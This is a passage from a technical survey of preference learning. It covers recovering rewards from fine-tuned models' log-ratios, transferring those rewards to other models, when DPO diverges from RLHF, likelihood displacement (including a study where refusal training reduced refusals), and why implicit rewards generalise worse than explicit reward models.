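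In the main experiment, the recovered rewards classified comments as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the method appears to have learned from 1,500 human-labelled comments, used in place of a perfectly tuned model's output. A scoring function trained on labelled comments can learn to detect toxicity whatever reward the language model had. When the demonstrations came from a model that RLHF had barely changed, accuracy for the smaller model was 50%, no better than guessing. Joselowitz and colleagues see this as a way to detect failed RLHF, which is reasonable, since a model whose probabilities hardly differ from its reference model's has log-ratios near zero and little reward to recover.

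The error analysis is less favourable to the smaller model's reward, which correctly classified 99% of the non-toxic test comments but only half of the toxic ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, that is an accuracy of about 75%.

The experiment did show the ambiguity clearly. The researchers saved the scoring function after each of 60 rounds of training. Eight of these versions classified comments about equally well but scored them quite differently. Some mainly penalised toxicity, and others mainly rewarded its absence. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this a strength, because the versions could represent the variety of human preferences. But all eight came from the same data, so their differences show how much the data left undetermined, not how people differ.

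In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test using the models' own output. They tuned several models of 135 to 410 million parameters on the score of a public toxicity classifier. They then collected 20,000 pairs of completions from each model, one from before tuning and one from after, and treated the later one as preferred. They compared maximum-margin learning with a *maximum-entropy* method, which uses the Bradley–Terry loss.

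With such pairs, the Bradley–Terry loss leads back to the log-ratio. Suppose we see two responses to one prompt and know that one came from each model. The odds that y₁ is the tuned model's response are

π(y₁ | x) · π_ref(y₂ | x) to π(y₂ | x) · π_ref(y₁ | x)

The logarithm of these odds is the log-ratio of y₁ minus the log-ratio of y₂, so the ideal solution is log(π/π_ref) plus a constant. The method estimates this from text alone, which makes it useful for models whose probabilities are not public. In this experiment the method could only approximate the ideal solution, because the scoring network received the completion without its prompt.

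Patel and colleagues tried to improve on both methods by focusing on "failures", the pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They found failures either from the scores alone or with the help of toxicity labels. The table gives results for the 410-million-parameter model. F1 combines precision and recall, and higher is better. STARC measures the distance from the known reward after removing differences in zero point and scale. Under the formula in the paper's main text, it ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for an exact reversal, and two unrelated sets of normally distributed scores would be about 1.4 apart.

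| Method | F1 | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found with labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found without labels | 0.802 | 0.822 |

According to the paper's text, the label-free version had the lowest distance, but in its results table both label-free versions had the highest distances. The version that was best at classification was therefore among the worst at matching the known reward. This may be because extra weight on difficult pairs changes the ideal solution, so it is no longer the log-ratio. The version that came closest to the known reward also had toxicity labels, which the model's behaviour doesn't provide.

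The paper also proves that stricter requirements on the failures shrink the set of possible rewards. The theorem is correct, but it is weaker than it sounds for the maximum-margin method. If a scoring function already ranks every pair correctly, multiplying all its scores by a large enough number will satisfy any margin. So unless the size of the scores is limited, a stricter margin rules out small-scale versions of these functions but none of their rankings.

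Both teams also used their recovered rewards to retune models. Joselowitz and colleagues' recovered reward lowered the smaller Pythia model's probability of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% for the true reward. For the larger model, both rewards lowered it only from about 24% to 22%. Patel and colleagues reached a toxicity rate of about 6% with failure-aware rewards, 9% with standard ones and 4% with the true reward. A recovered reward can evidently be good enough for training without being close to the original, since many scoring functions that penalise insults will reduce them.

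### Adding one model's log-ratio to another model

The second prediction was that a log-ratio should work on a model other than the one it came from. Let π_S be a different model, usually a larger one. If we train it on the first model's implicit reward with the same β, the optimum is

π_S(y | x) · ( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) / Z(x)

Suppose the larger model gives A, B and C probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%. Multiplying those probabilities by the small model's ratios of 0.46, 1.26 and 3.43 and rescaling gives 7%, 20% and 73%. If the larger model imitated the small tuned one instead, its probabilities would be 28%, 38% and 34%, making C less likely than before even though the small model's training had rewarded it most.

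Emulated fine-tuning, by Mitchell and colleagues, and proxy-tuning, by Liu and colleagues, applied this idea without training the large model. At each token, they take the difference in log-probabilities or logits between a small tuned model and its untuned version, and add it to those of the large model. Normalising after every token is exact when the large model is identical to the untuned small model, because the soft value of the log-ratios is then 0 at every point in the text. A large model with different probabilities for how the text continues generally has soft values that aren't 0, and adding log-ratios one token at a time leaves them out.

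*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) uses the log-ratio to write better training examples. Its authors tuned models of about 3 billion parameters with DPO, then generated text from them by *contrastive decoding*, which scores each possible next token by

log π(a | s) − (1 − α) · log π_ref(a | s)

where α is between 0 and 1. At α = 1 this is the tuned model's ordinary log-probability, and at α = 0 it is the log-ratio. Tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's probability are excluded, which avoids most of the unreliable ratios. If A, B and C were single tokens, α = 0.5 would give probabilities of 17%, 32% and 51%, so C would overtake B. A larger model then learned to imitate the generated text, and in a second stage DPO trained it to prefer that text to its own.

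The average score on two tests of chat answers rose from 35.2 to 52.7 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 26.5 to 41.6 for Llama 3 8B. Imitating the small tuned model's ordinary output gave only 35.9 and 27.2. The method also worked across model families. Qwen2.5-7B reached 51.7 with a small Llama model as the source, and Llama 3 8B reached 42.8 with a small Qwen model. The two models don't need the same vocabulary, because the larger one learns from finished text.

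This is good evidence that log-ratios can pick out better text, but the larger model never receives the log-ratio as a reward for its own responses. WSPO, the closest competing method that transfers the log-ratio itself, scored 25.6 with Qwen, below the untrained model. That comparison is unfair to WSPO because the experimenters trained it on the small model's output instead of the outside responses it normally uses, which they acknowledge lowers its performance. The theory also has a gap, because the paper's proof that a smaller α always raises the expected log-ratio multiplies π by (π/π_ref)^(1−α), which is not the distribution that contrastive decoding defines. In the experiments, though, the log-ratio did rise steadily as α fell.

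Feng and colleagues tested the transfer of rewards more directly. Their method, Direct-OPD, lets the larger model write its own responses and rewards it with the small model's log-ratio, minus a KL penalty for moving away from where it started. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had raised the small model, R1-Distill-1.5B, from 28.5% to 51.3% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The larger R1-Distill-7B already scored 56.7%. Training it to imitate the tuned small model lowered its score to about 50%, but using the small model's log-ratio as the reward raised it to 63.1%. The same method improved Qwen3-4B, which started even further ahead of the small model, from 72.5% to 77.6%.

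These results are hard to explain as imitation, since the students were already better than the model that supplied the reward. For the same number of training steps, the transfer route also took less computing time and produced a better model than reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter model directly. Direct training took about 320 hours on 32 processors, while training the small model took 160 hours and the transfer added about 4 hours on 8 processors.

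The experiments ran into the limits described above. The scale of the small model's reward is unknown, and no single β suited every pair of models, so Feng and colleagues used a controller that raises β by 1% when the average reward in a batch is positive and lowers it by 1% when it is negative. A higher log-ratio reward also didn't reliably mean better answers. Qwen3-1.7B moved further in the direction of the small model's log-ratio when trained on responses of up to 6,000 tokens than on responses of up to 2,000, but its average accuracy was lower, at 45.6% against 48.8%. The researchers suggest that late in a long response the student writes text unfamiliar to both small models, where the log-ratio is large but unreliable. Direct-OPD also credits each token only with its own log-ratio, so it ignores soft values, as proxy-tuning does.

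### Scaling the log-ratio

Since two checkpoints don't fix the scale of a reward, a developer can choose a new one. Yang and colleagues multiply the log-ratio by a factor λ, so that the target for the student is

log π(y | x) = log π_T(y | x) + (λ − 1) · log( π_T(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − log Z(x)

At λ = 1, the model being trained imitates the teacher. Values between 0 and 1 give a mixture of the teacher and the reference, and values above 1 go beyond the teacher, which Yang and colleagues call *extrapolation*. If the teacher is the exact optimum for some β, the target is the optimum for β/λ. In the three-answer example, λ = 1.25 turns the optimum for β = 1 into the one for β = 0.8, and C moves ahead of B, 43% to 37%.

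In the first experiments, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then used the result as a teacher for the original Qwen3-4B. The teacher averaged 46.0% on four sets of competition problems. The student scored 46.5% when trained by imitation and 48.0% when trained with λ = 1.25. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher's score only to 46.9%, so extra training alone didn't explain the student's advantage. In programming, the student trained with λ = 1.25 scored 62.1%, compared with 61.2% for the teacher. Training could become unstable at λ = 1.5, and responses grew longer as λ rose.

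The method was less dependable in later tests. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *REOPD*, started from the same Qwen3-4B model and confirmed the gain in mathematics. In programming, however, λ = 1.25 scored 61.7%, below the 62.6% for plain imitation, while the best value, 1.5, scored 63.6%. They then varied λ automatically, using less extrapolation on tokens where the student and teacher disagreed. This scored 47.7% in mathematics and 63.5% in programming, about the same as the best fixed value for each subject. Adjusting λ automatically avoids having to search for the best value, but there is no sign that it extracts a better reward.

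*D²-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) compares these methods with its own on three pairs of Qwen3 models. The scores are averages over three sets of competition problems, from one training run per method.

| Teacher and student | Imitation | Extrapolation with fixed λ | Direct-OPD | D²-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B to 4B | 27.6 | 32.1 | 34.1 | 47.2 |
| 4B to 1.7B | 14.2 | 20.0 | 18.3 | 22.3 |
| 30B to 8B, teacher's reference missing | 38.9 | 33.8 | 44.5 | 46.3 |

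In the last row, the researchers had no earlier version of the teacher, so they used the student's starting point as the reference. The log-ratio then included every difference between a large tuned model and a small untuned one, and extrapolation did worse than imitation. The wrong reference can't fully explain this, because Direct-OPD used the same log-ratio and improved on imitation. Yang and colleagues also used the student's starting point as the reference for the same 30B teacher, and extrapolation raised their 4B student from 42.6% to 45.3%. That student had already had instruction training, so its starting point may have been a less misleading reference. In a separate test, they had the earlier version of a smaller teacher, and using it as the reference improved the results.

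Fang and colleagues attribute part of the trouble to tokens that the teacher rarely predicts. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.1% under the teacher and one in a billion under the reference, a ratio of a million, while the other tokens have about the same probability under both. With λ = 1.25, the target multiplies the teacher's probability by the fourth root of that ratio, about 32, and the token ends up at about 3% after normalization. With λ = 1.5, it multiplies by the square root, 1,000, and the token ends up at about 50%. An error in one tiny reference probability can therefore dominate the target, even if the log-ratios are accurate on average for text that the teacher would write.

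Their method limits the KL divergence between the target and the teacher at each token. It also combines the teacher's log-ratio against its own reference with its log-ratio against the student's starting point, giving more weight to whichever reference is closer to the teacher. In the 8B-to-4B setting, removing the hard limit lowered the score from 47.2 to 43.3, and removing extrapolation lowered it to 34.2. The log-ratio evidently contained useful information that imitation had missed, but the student benefited most when the target stayed close to text the teacher was likely to generate. These distillation experiments measured skill at mathematics and programming, so they don't show whether a model's preferences about tone, honesty or harm would also transfer.

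## When does DPO stop being equivalent to training on a reward model?

DPO is guaranteed to match RLHF only if the policy can represent any distribution over responses. A neural network can't, because changing its weights to make one response more probable also changes the probabilities of many others. The match also requires the implicit reward to be correct for every possible response, but the DPO loss depends only on the responses in the dataset. Neither condition holds in practice, and the two failures cause different kinds of error.

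### Rewards that the network can't express

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, asked what happens when the true reward is not realizable, meaning that no setting of the weights has it as its implicit reward. Even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, DPO must then settle for the closest reward that the network can express. They prove that "closest" means the smallest value of

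Σ n(y₁, y₂) · KL( p(y₁, y₂) ‖ p̂(y₁, y₂) ), summed over all pairs

Here p is the true probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂, p̂ is the probability the implicit reward predicts, and n is the number of times the pair appears in the dataset. Geometrically, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of realizable rewards. If the true reward is realizable, the sum can reach zero and the counts make no difference. Otherwise the result depends on which pairs the data collectors chose to compare.

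Their example has one prompt and three answers. The best answer has a reward of 2, the middle one 1 and the worst 0. The policy has a single adjustable weight, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^−θ (best), e^θ (middle) and 1 (worst). The reference policy has θ = 0, so it gives each answer a probability of one third and its average reward is 1. With β = 1, the implicit reward of the middle answer is θ higher than that of the worst and 2θ higher than that of the best. The true differences are 1 and −1, so no value of θ matches both.

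Suppose that almost all the comparisons are between the middling answer and the worst. People prefer the middling one 73% of the time, and DPO reproduces this by setting θ to 1. The policy then gives the middling answer 67% of the time, the worst 24% and the best only 9%, and the average reward falls to 0.85. The votes were honest and the loss is at its minimum, but the policy has moved away from an answer that people would have preferred to both of the others. With less extreme counts the damage is smaller, and with balanced counts it disappears:

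| Middling vs. best | Best vs. worst | Middling vs. worst | θ | Probability of best answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | −0.43 | 48% | 1.17 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 0.40 | 21% | 0.90 |
| almost none | almost none | almost all | 1.00 | 9% | 0.85 |

A separate reward model without this limit could learn the true rewards from any of these mixtures, given enough votes on each pair. Reinforcement learning would then choose the θ that maximizes the average reward minus the KL penalty. At β = 1, that θ is about −1, which gives the best answer a probability of 66% and yields an average reward of 1.42. If the reward model is accurate, this second stage can't lower the average reward below the reference policy's, because the reference policy is always one of the candidates and has no KL penalty.

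### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, uses the fact that many different rewards have the same effect on a limited policy. Near θ = 0, a small increase in θ moves probability from the best answer to the middling one and doesn't change the probability of the worst. Adding a reward that scores the best and middling answers equally therefore doesn't change the RLHF solution. AuxDPO adds an adjustable number δ to each response's implicit reward, and restricts these numbers to combinations that leave the RLHF solution unchanged. In the example, the rewards of 2, 1 and 0 split into 0.5, −0.5 and 0, which the policy can express with θ = −0.5, and 1.5, 1.5 and 0, which δ supplies. The sum fits every comparison exactly, so the counts no longer affect the result.

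With θ = −0.5, the policy gives the best answer 51% of the time, for an average reward of 1.20. This moves the policy in the right direction, but only halfway to the RLHF solution. The argument relies on a linear approximation of how the policy changes with θ, which is accurate only when β is large enough to keep the policy near the reference.

For a language model and n pairs, the loss is

−(1/n) Σ log σ( r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) + δ_w − δ_l ) + λ · ‖ average of δ · ∇log π_ref ‖²

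with the average running over the 2n responses. The second term penalises any δ that would shift the RLHF solution. A difficulty arises with large networks, because each gradient in that term has one entry per weight. When a model has billions of weights and the dataset has far fewer responses, the gradients will usually be linearly independent, so the term vanishes only if every δ is zero, which leaves ordinary DPO. Gopalan and colleagues add another term that keeps δ away from zero, so the method they run on large models is looser than the one in their theorem.

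AuxDPO nonetheless worked well in tests. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained on general chat preferences, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Training on MMLU-Pro questions instead brought accuracy to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. However, IPO did better than AuxDPO in at least one setting with a smaller model, and AuxDPO reserved about three times as much memory as DPO on most of the processors. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from correcting misspecification. A separate δ for every response could also soften the effect of mislabelled pairs, which would help even if the network could express the true reward.

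### Many policies with the same loss

Even if a policy can represent any distribution over answers, the data may not determine which one it learns. Take the earlier answers A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and suppose that the dataset compares only A with B. At β = 1, DPO then makes B 1.36 times as likely as A but leaves the probability of C undetermined. The RLHF optimum (28%, 38%, 34%) has this ratio, but so do a policy that never gives C (42%, 58%, 0%) and one that gives it 90% of the time (4%, 6%, 90%), so all three have the same loss.

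The Bradley–Terry model has a long-standing identifiability problem. Comparisons determine the reward gaps uniquely only if chains of comparisons link all the responses and no group of responses wins every comparison with the rest. Preference datasets rarely come close to meeting these conditions, since most compare only two of the enormous number of possible responses to each prompt.

Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, conclude that DPO can miss the RLHF optimum because that optimum is only one of its many minimisers. They replace Bradley–Terry with an energy-based model, which normalises over all responses instead of two. In a Boltzmann distribution, the probabilities fix every difference in energy, so the best fit is unique. The full sum is as hard to compute as any partition function,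 so their training loss, energy preference alignment (EPA), uses a sample of it:

−log( exp(r̂(x, y_w)) / ( exp(r̂(x, y_w)) + Σ exp(r̂(x, y′)) ) )

The EPA training loss sums over the rejected responses to the prompt and many "weak negatives", which are responses to other prompts and so need no extra collection. With a single rejected response and no weak negatives, this is the DPO loss. DPO lets a policy move probability to irrelevant text without raising the loss, and the weak negatives prevent this. EPA scored consistently higher than DPO on open benchmarks. However, the uniqueness result applies to the full sum, which the training loss only approaches as the number of negatives grows. Weak negatives also probably teach the model little about responses that are fluent and relevant but subtly bad, because an answer to another prompt is easy to recognise as wrong.

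### Responses outside the data

An explicit reward model fitted to the same pairs has the same gap in its data, so it extrapolates a score for C from what it has learned about similar text. But reinforcement learning then samples responses from the policy and penalizes any departure from the reference model. DPO lacks this check because it never samples from the policy.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a formal separation. Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers with rewards of 1 and 0, and never gives a third. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives the first two answers 73% and 27%. A policy that gives the three answers 66%, 24% and 10% has log-ratios only 0.11 below the optimal policy's on each of the first two, so its implicit reward is nearly perfect on everything the reference model would write. But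 its KL divergence from the reference model, and therefore its penalty, is infinite. Real networks never assign a probability of exactly zero, so the penalty is finite in practice but may still be very large.

Two-stage training rules this out as long as the reward model's scores are bounded. If they lie between −R and R, changing the policy can raise the average score by at most 2R. The best policy must do at least as well as the reference model on the penalised objective, so its KL divergence from the reference model can't exceed 2R/β. Song and colleagues show that RLHF needs good data coverage only for policies within that bound, while DPO's guarantee requires *global coverage*, which means that no policy could make any response more than C times as probable as the reference model does.

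Global coverage is unrealistic for text. A response of 200 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each has a reference probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, so C would have to be at least 10⁶⁰, and the bound on DPO's error is proportional to C. The guarantee for RLHF may not be useful either. With scores between −5 and 5 and β = 0.05, it allows a divergence of 200, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that the constant in their bound can grow exponentially with the permitted divergence. Gopalan and colleagues note that the argument shows only that bad policies with accurate implicit rewards exist, not that DPO would find them. They also point out that DPO fails in their own example despite perfect coverage, with every answer having a probability of one third. The two results are compatible because Song and colleagues' guarantee assumes an implicit reward close to the true one, and none exists in that example.

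Song and colleagues propose HyPO, which adds a KL penalty, measured on the policy's own responses, to the DPO loss. These responses need no labels or reward model. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO's win rate was 50.5% and DPO's was 44.4%, while their KL divergences were 49 and 69. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, HyPO's length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7% and DPO's was 28.4%. HyPO still did worse than PPO on summaries, so better control of the divergence explains only part of the gap between DPO and RLHF.

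### Preferred answers that lose probability

DPO often makes both responses in a pair less probable, so other responses must become more probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment* and investigated which responses gain probability. Others had attributed it to limited model capacity, interference between training examples, or the earlier supervised fine-tuning stage. But Razin and colleagues found it even with one prompt and two single-token responses, and also in models that had skipped supervised fine-tuning.

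The prompt was a question about whether the model agreed with a statement. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 85% to as little as 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 98% to 39% and raised the probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Maybe". The change was sometimes harmless: training Llama to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 99% to 3%, but that probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

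The explanation lies in the network's last layer, where each token has a fixed list of numbers called its output vector. A token's logit is the dot product of its output vector and a vector that represents the text so far. DPO moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred token's output vector minus the rejected token's. The more similar the two tokens are, the more of their meaning cancels in the subtraction.

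Suppose that the output vectors are (2, 1) for "No", (2, 2) for "Never" and (−2, −1) for "Yes", where the numbers are invented and the first coordinate represents negation. The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, −1), which has no negation component. Moving one unit in this direction lowers the logit of "No" by 1, lowers that of "Never" by 2, and raises that of "Yes" by 1. If the probabilities start at 85%, 10% and 5%, they become 68%, 3% and 29% after one unit, and 24%, 0.4% and 76% after two. The loss falls at every step because the ratio of the probability of "No" to that of "Never" keeps rising.

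For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure, the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES):

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

Researchers scored each preference pair in a dataset using H_w and H_l, the sums of the network's internal vectors over the positions of the preferred and the rejected response, respectively. They ranked the pairs by score and trained models on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The preferred responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores. The number of differences in wording between the two responses barely predicted this loss.

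Their safety experiment shows how much harm this can do. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, generated two responses to each request, and trained the models with DPO to prefer refusals. The refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so the training resembled the choice between "No" and "Never" and shifted probability toward compliant responses. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores made the models refuse more often than before training. Adding an imitation term for the preferred responses also prevented the drop, but increased refusals less.

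Displacement is sometimes desirable, because a better policy should make both responses in a pair less probable if neither is very good. Song and colleagues simulated this with 100 responses described by 16 features each. The preference data covered 50 of the responses and left out the best one. Both DPO and reinforcement learning lowered the average log-probability of preferred responses and raised that of the best response, because the shared features let them generalise to it. In a second simulation, where the responses had no features in common, DPO raised the average probability of responses outside the preference data even though it had no information about their quality.

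These 2024 studies described training steps and missing data, which left open whether better optimisation or more comparisons would solve the problem. A later example from Gopalan and colleagues partly resolves this, because the best answer loses probability and a worse one gains it even with unlimited data and an exactly minimised loss. The order of the two answers is reversed, whereas in Razin and colleagues' cases the preferred response at least gains on the rejected one. Filtering out pairs that are too similar wouldn't help here, since the cause is the mixture of comparisons and the limits of the policy.

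### Is a reward easier to learn than a policy?

All these mechanisms show how DPO can go wrong, but they don't fully explain why training a reward model first should help. The reward model learns from the same comparisons, then labels the policy's new responses without any further human judgement. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) starts from this puzzle. It proves that the two methods produce the same policy if the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy and the policy can reach the optimum.

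They then tried to make the experiment match the theorem. Policies and reward models started from the same Pythia network and learned from the same comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used DPO for both routes so that they weren't comparing two different algorithms. In the two-stage version, called *online DPO*, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom ones became a new training pair. The two-stage version still did better by 10 to 12 percentage points when both started from the imitation model, and the gap was about the same with small and large fractions of the data. A round of online DPO also improved a policy that had already been through ordinary DPO on the same human comparisons.

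The evidence was weak for several explanations of the gap. Running ordinary DPO for twice as long didn't close it. The KL penalty can't be the only cause, since both versions used the same one. Nearly tripling the number of prompts on which the policy generated summaries barely helped, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples make the search easier. When all the comparisons came from one model's output, online DPO still improved on the DPO policy, so the reward model's advantage doesn't depend on unusually varied data. Swamy and colleagues say that these factors may still contribute.

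Their preferred explanation is a *generation–verification gap*, meaning that judging a response can be simpler than producing one. Checking a route through a maze only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but finding one requires the right turn at every junction. Similarly, a policy's logits have to include the soft value of everything that could follow each token, while an explicit reward model only has to score finished text. If training finds simple functions more easily than complicated ones, the reward model will learn a simple reward from limited data. Reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches the much larger set of all policies.

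In support of this, reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as reward models of the same size. Swamy and colleagues also tested two predictions. When summaries could have only two words, so that generating was hardly more complex than judging, online DPO improved on ordinary DPO by at most about 1 percentage point. When the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written summary appear in the same order in the model's summary, online DPO gave no improvement. Judging by ROUGE-L requires having the human summary, and copying that summary would earn a perfect score, so generating is no harder than judging.

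Each test's result has another possible explanation. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so the data cover them better, and the coverage theory also predicts a smaller gap. A reward model has no access to the human-written summary of a post outside its training data, so in the ROUGE-L test it may have been too inaccurate to help. The hypothesis also predicts that the gap will vanish with unlimited data, but in these experiments it didn't shrink as the data grew. Swamy and colleagues think the dataset was still too small, which is plausible but leaves that prediction untested. The hypothesis is the best supported of those they considered, though coverage could explain part of the same evidence.

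### When each method has the advantage

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) distinguish four cases by what the reward model and the policy can express. Gopalan and colleagues' three answers can illustrate all four. The table gives the average reward minus the KL penalty, assuming unlimited votes in the ratio 5 : 5 : 50 and β = 1. On this measure, the unchanged reference policy scores 1.00. A "limited" network can express only the rewards or policies available with the single weight θ.

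| Reward model | Policy | Two-stage training | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Unlimited | Limited | 1.15 | 0.84 |
| Limited | Unlimited | 0.84 | 1.31 |
| Limited | Limited | 0.84 | 0.84 |

DPO has the advantage in the third row because it doesn't use the faulty reward model. In the last row, both methods learn the same wrong reward. If both networks are limited in different ways, either method can win. Shi and colleagues also prove that when the policy is limited and the reward model is accurate, collecting new human comparisons of the policy's own responses doesn't guarantee that DPO will match two-stage training. If the reward model and the policy share the same limits, new comparisons can make DPO better than two-stage training on a fixed dataset.

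Experiments with GPT-2 Large tested these predictions, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. When the policy was limited by freezing the first half of its layers, RLHF beat online DPO. When the reward model was limited by training only its last block and its output, online DPO beat RLHF. The experiments were small, but they varied one cause at a time, which isn't possible when comparing published chat models.

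Shi and colleagues find that reward models have a further advantage when data is limited, even if both networks could express the right answer. They analyse a two-token task in which each token has d features and the reward for the first token depends on only k of them. A reward model fitted to find such a sparse pattern has an error of about k · log d / n after n comparisons, while DPO's error is about d/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, k · log d is about 69, while d is 1,000. DPO can't exploit the sparsity in the same way because its score for the first token includes the soft value of the second, which depends on the reference model and can involve every feature.

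This is a precise version of Swamy and colleagues' idea, although the proof covers a specially constructed task. It also relies on a search for the best set of k features, which quickly becomes impractical as d grows. For a faster method, Shi and colleagues prove only an error of about √(k · log d / n), which is no better than DPO's error at the sample sizes where their lower bound for DPO applies. In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, explicit reward models did learn the preferences better than DPO, and their lead was larger when there were fewer comparisons. (How well the two kinds of reward judge unfamiliar answers is a separate question.)

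DPO trains a policy to rank existing responses well, which is different from generating good ones. Some researchers call this difference the *reward–generation gap*. The policy that gives C nine times out of ten ranks A and B perfectly, but at most one in ten of its responses is A or B. Two-stage training narrows the gap by using the reward model to score the policy's own responses, provided the scores are accurate.

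DPO is therefore most competitive when the reward model is weak, when responses are short, or when the comparisons are plentiful, balanced and between clearly different answers. In Razin and colleagues' safety tests, for example, DPO caused no displacement when people had labelled pairs drawn from a varied set of models. Shi and colleagues cite a weak reward model as a reason for DPO's early success against PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' film-review experiment. That can't be the whole reason, because DPO also beat the version of PPO that used the true reward. An accurate reward helps little if the reinforcement learning step doesn't get close to its optimum, and DPO avoids that step.

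## Why do implicit rewards judge new answers worse than explicit ones?

An explicit and an implicit reward model can start from the same network and train on the same comparisons with the same Bradley–Terry loss, differing only in how they compute the score. Even so, the implicit model usually makes more mistakes on answers outside the training data.

At each position in a text, a language model computes a long list of numbers, its *hidden representation* of the text so far. An explicit reward model takes the representation h(x, y) at the end of the answer and multiplies it by one learned list, u:

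r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

An implicit reward model keeps the language model's usual output layer, which has an output vector for every token, and scores a whole answer as β · log(π/π_ref).

### The size of the gap

In theory, the two kinds of reward agree if the data are unlimited. But in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found that DPO's implicit reward fitted the training comparisons but generalised less well than an explicit model. They report that its accuracy dropped by 3% on average, and by 7% at most, over five tests on data unlike the training set.

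Newer tests have found larger differences. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models write four answers in different styles for each of 1,097 tasks, then write prompts that each suited only one of the four. The explicit reward model from Tulu 3, an openly released family of chat models, picked the better-suited of two answers 62.7% of the time. The implicit reward of the DPO model with the same 8-billion-parameter backbone did so 55.4% of the time. With all four answers to choose from, where guessing would score 25%, the explicit model scored 39.3% and the implicit reward 31.1%.

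A model with an explicit readout can still do poorly. One older explicit model in the same benchmark scored 50.0% on pairs, while the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which uses log-probabilities without a reference model, scored 61.3%. The benchmark may favour the endogenous reward, because a prompt written to call for a particular answer also tends to make that answer more probable.

### Ranking answers without being able to write them

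In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) disprove one explanation for the gap, which is that an implicit reward model must learn to produce correct answers as well as recognise them. The explanation starts from the fact that raising the reward of a correct answer also raises its probability. If the model therefore had to learn both tasks, and producing correct answers were harder than recognising them, its judgement should suffer.

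The proof constructs a suitable model by multiplying the reference model's probability of every correct answer by exp(δ/β), then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is the RLHF optimum for a verifiable reward of δ. Every correct answer has an implicit reward exactly δ higher than every incorrect one, so the model ranks every such pair correctly. But its chance of writing a correct answer is at most exp(δ/β) times the reference model's. If the reference model solves a problem once in a billion attempts and δ = β, the new model solves it fewer than three times in a billion.

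That factor can be large. At β = 0.01, the value used in the experiments, a reward gap of 1 would allow a factor of e¹⁰⁰. But ranking needs only a gap above zero, so the argument against the two-jobs explanation still holds. The theorem shows only that such a model exists, while an experiment showed that ordinary training can find something like it.

The experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph (a network of points) that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one efficiently in every large graph. Razin and colleagues generated 1,000 training graphs and 200 test graphs with ten points each. For each graph, the preferred answer was a valid cycle and the rejected answer was an ordering of the points that didn't form one. They trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B. On the test graphs,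 the implicit model was right 99.3% of the time and the explicit model 98.0%. When the implicit model had one attempt per graph to write a cycle itself, it never produced a valid one.

The model could have become many times better at finding cycles and still have failed on every graph, because a random ordering of ten points traces a given cycle only about once in 181,000 tries. The task also suits an implicit reward, because every invalid ordering includes at least one step between two unconnected points, and the network can detect that fault at a single token. An essay whose argument fails only when read as a whole could be harder to score this way. But the experiment does show that an implicit reward can be accurate even when writing an answer is much harder than checking one.

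Swamy and colleagues used that difference to explain why DPO policies do worse than those trained with a separate reward model. Razin and colleagues accept that it may contribute to the policies' performance but deny that it explains the ranking errors.

### What one comparison teaches each model

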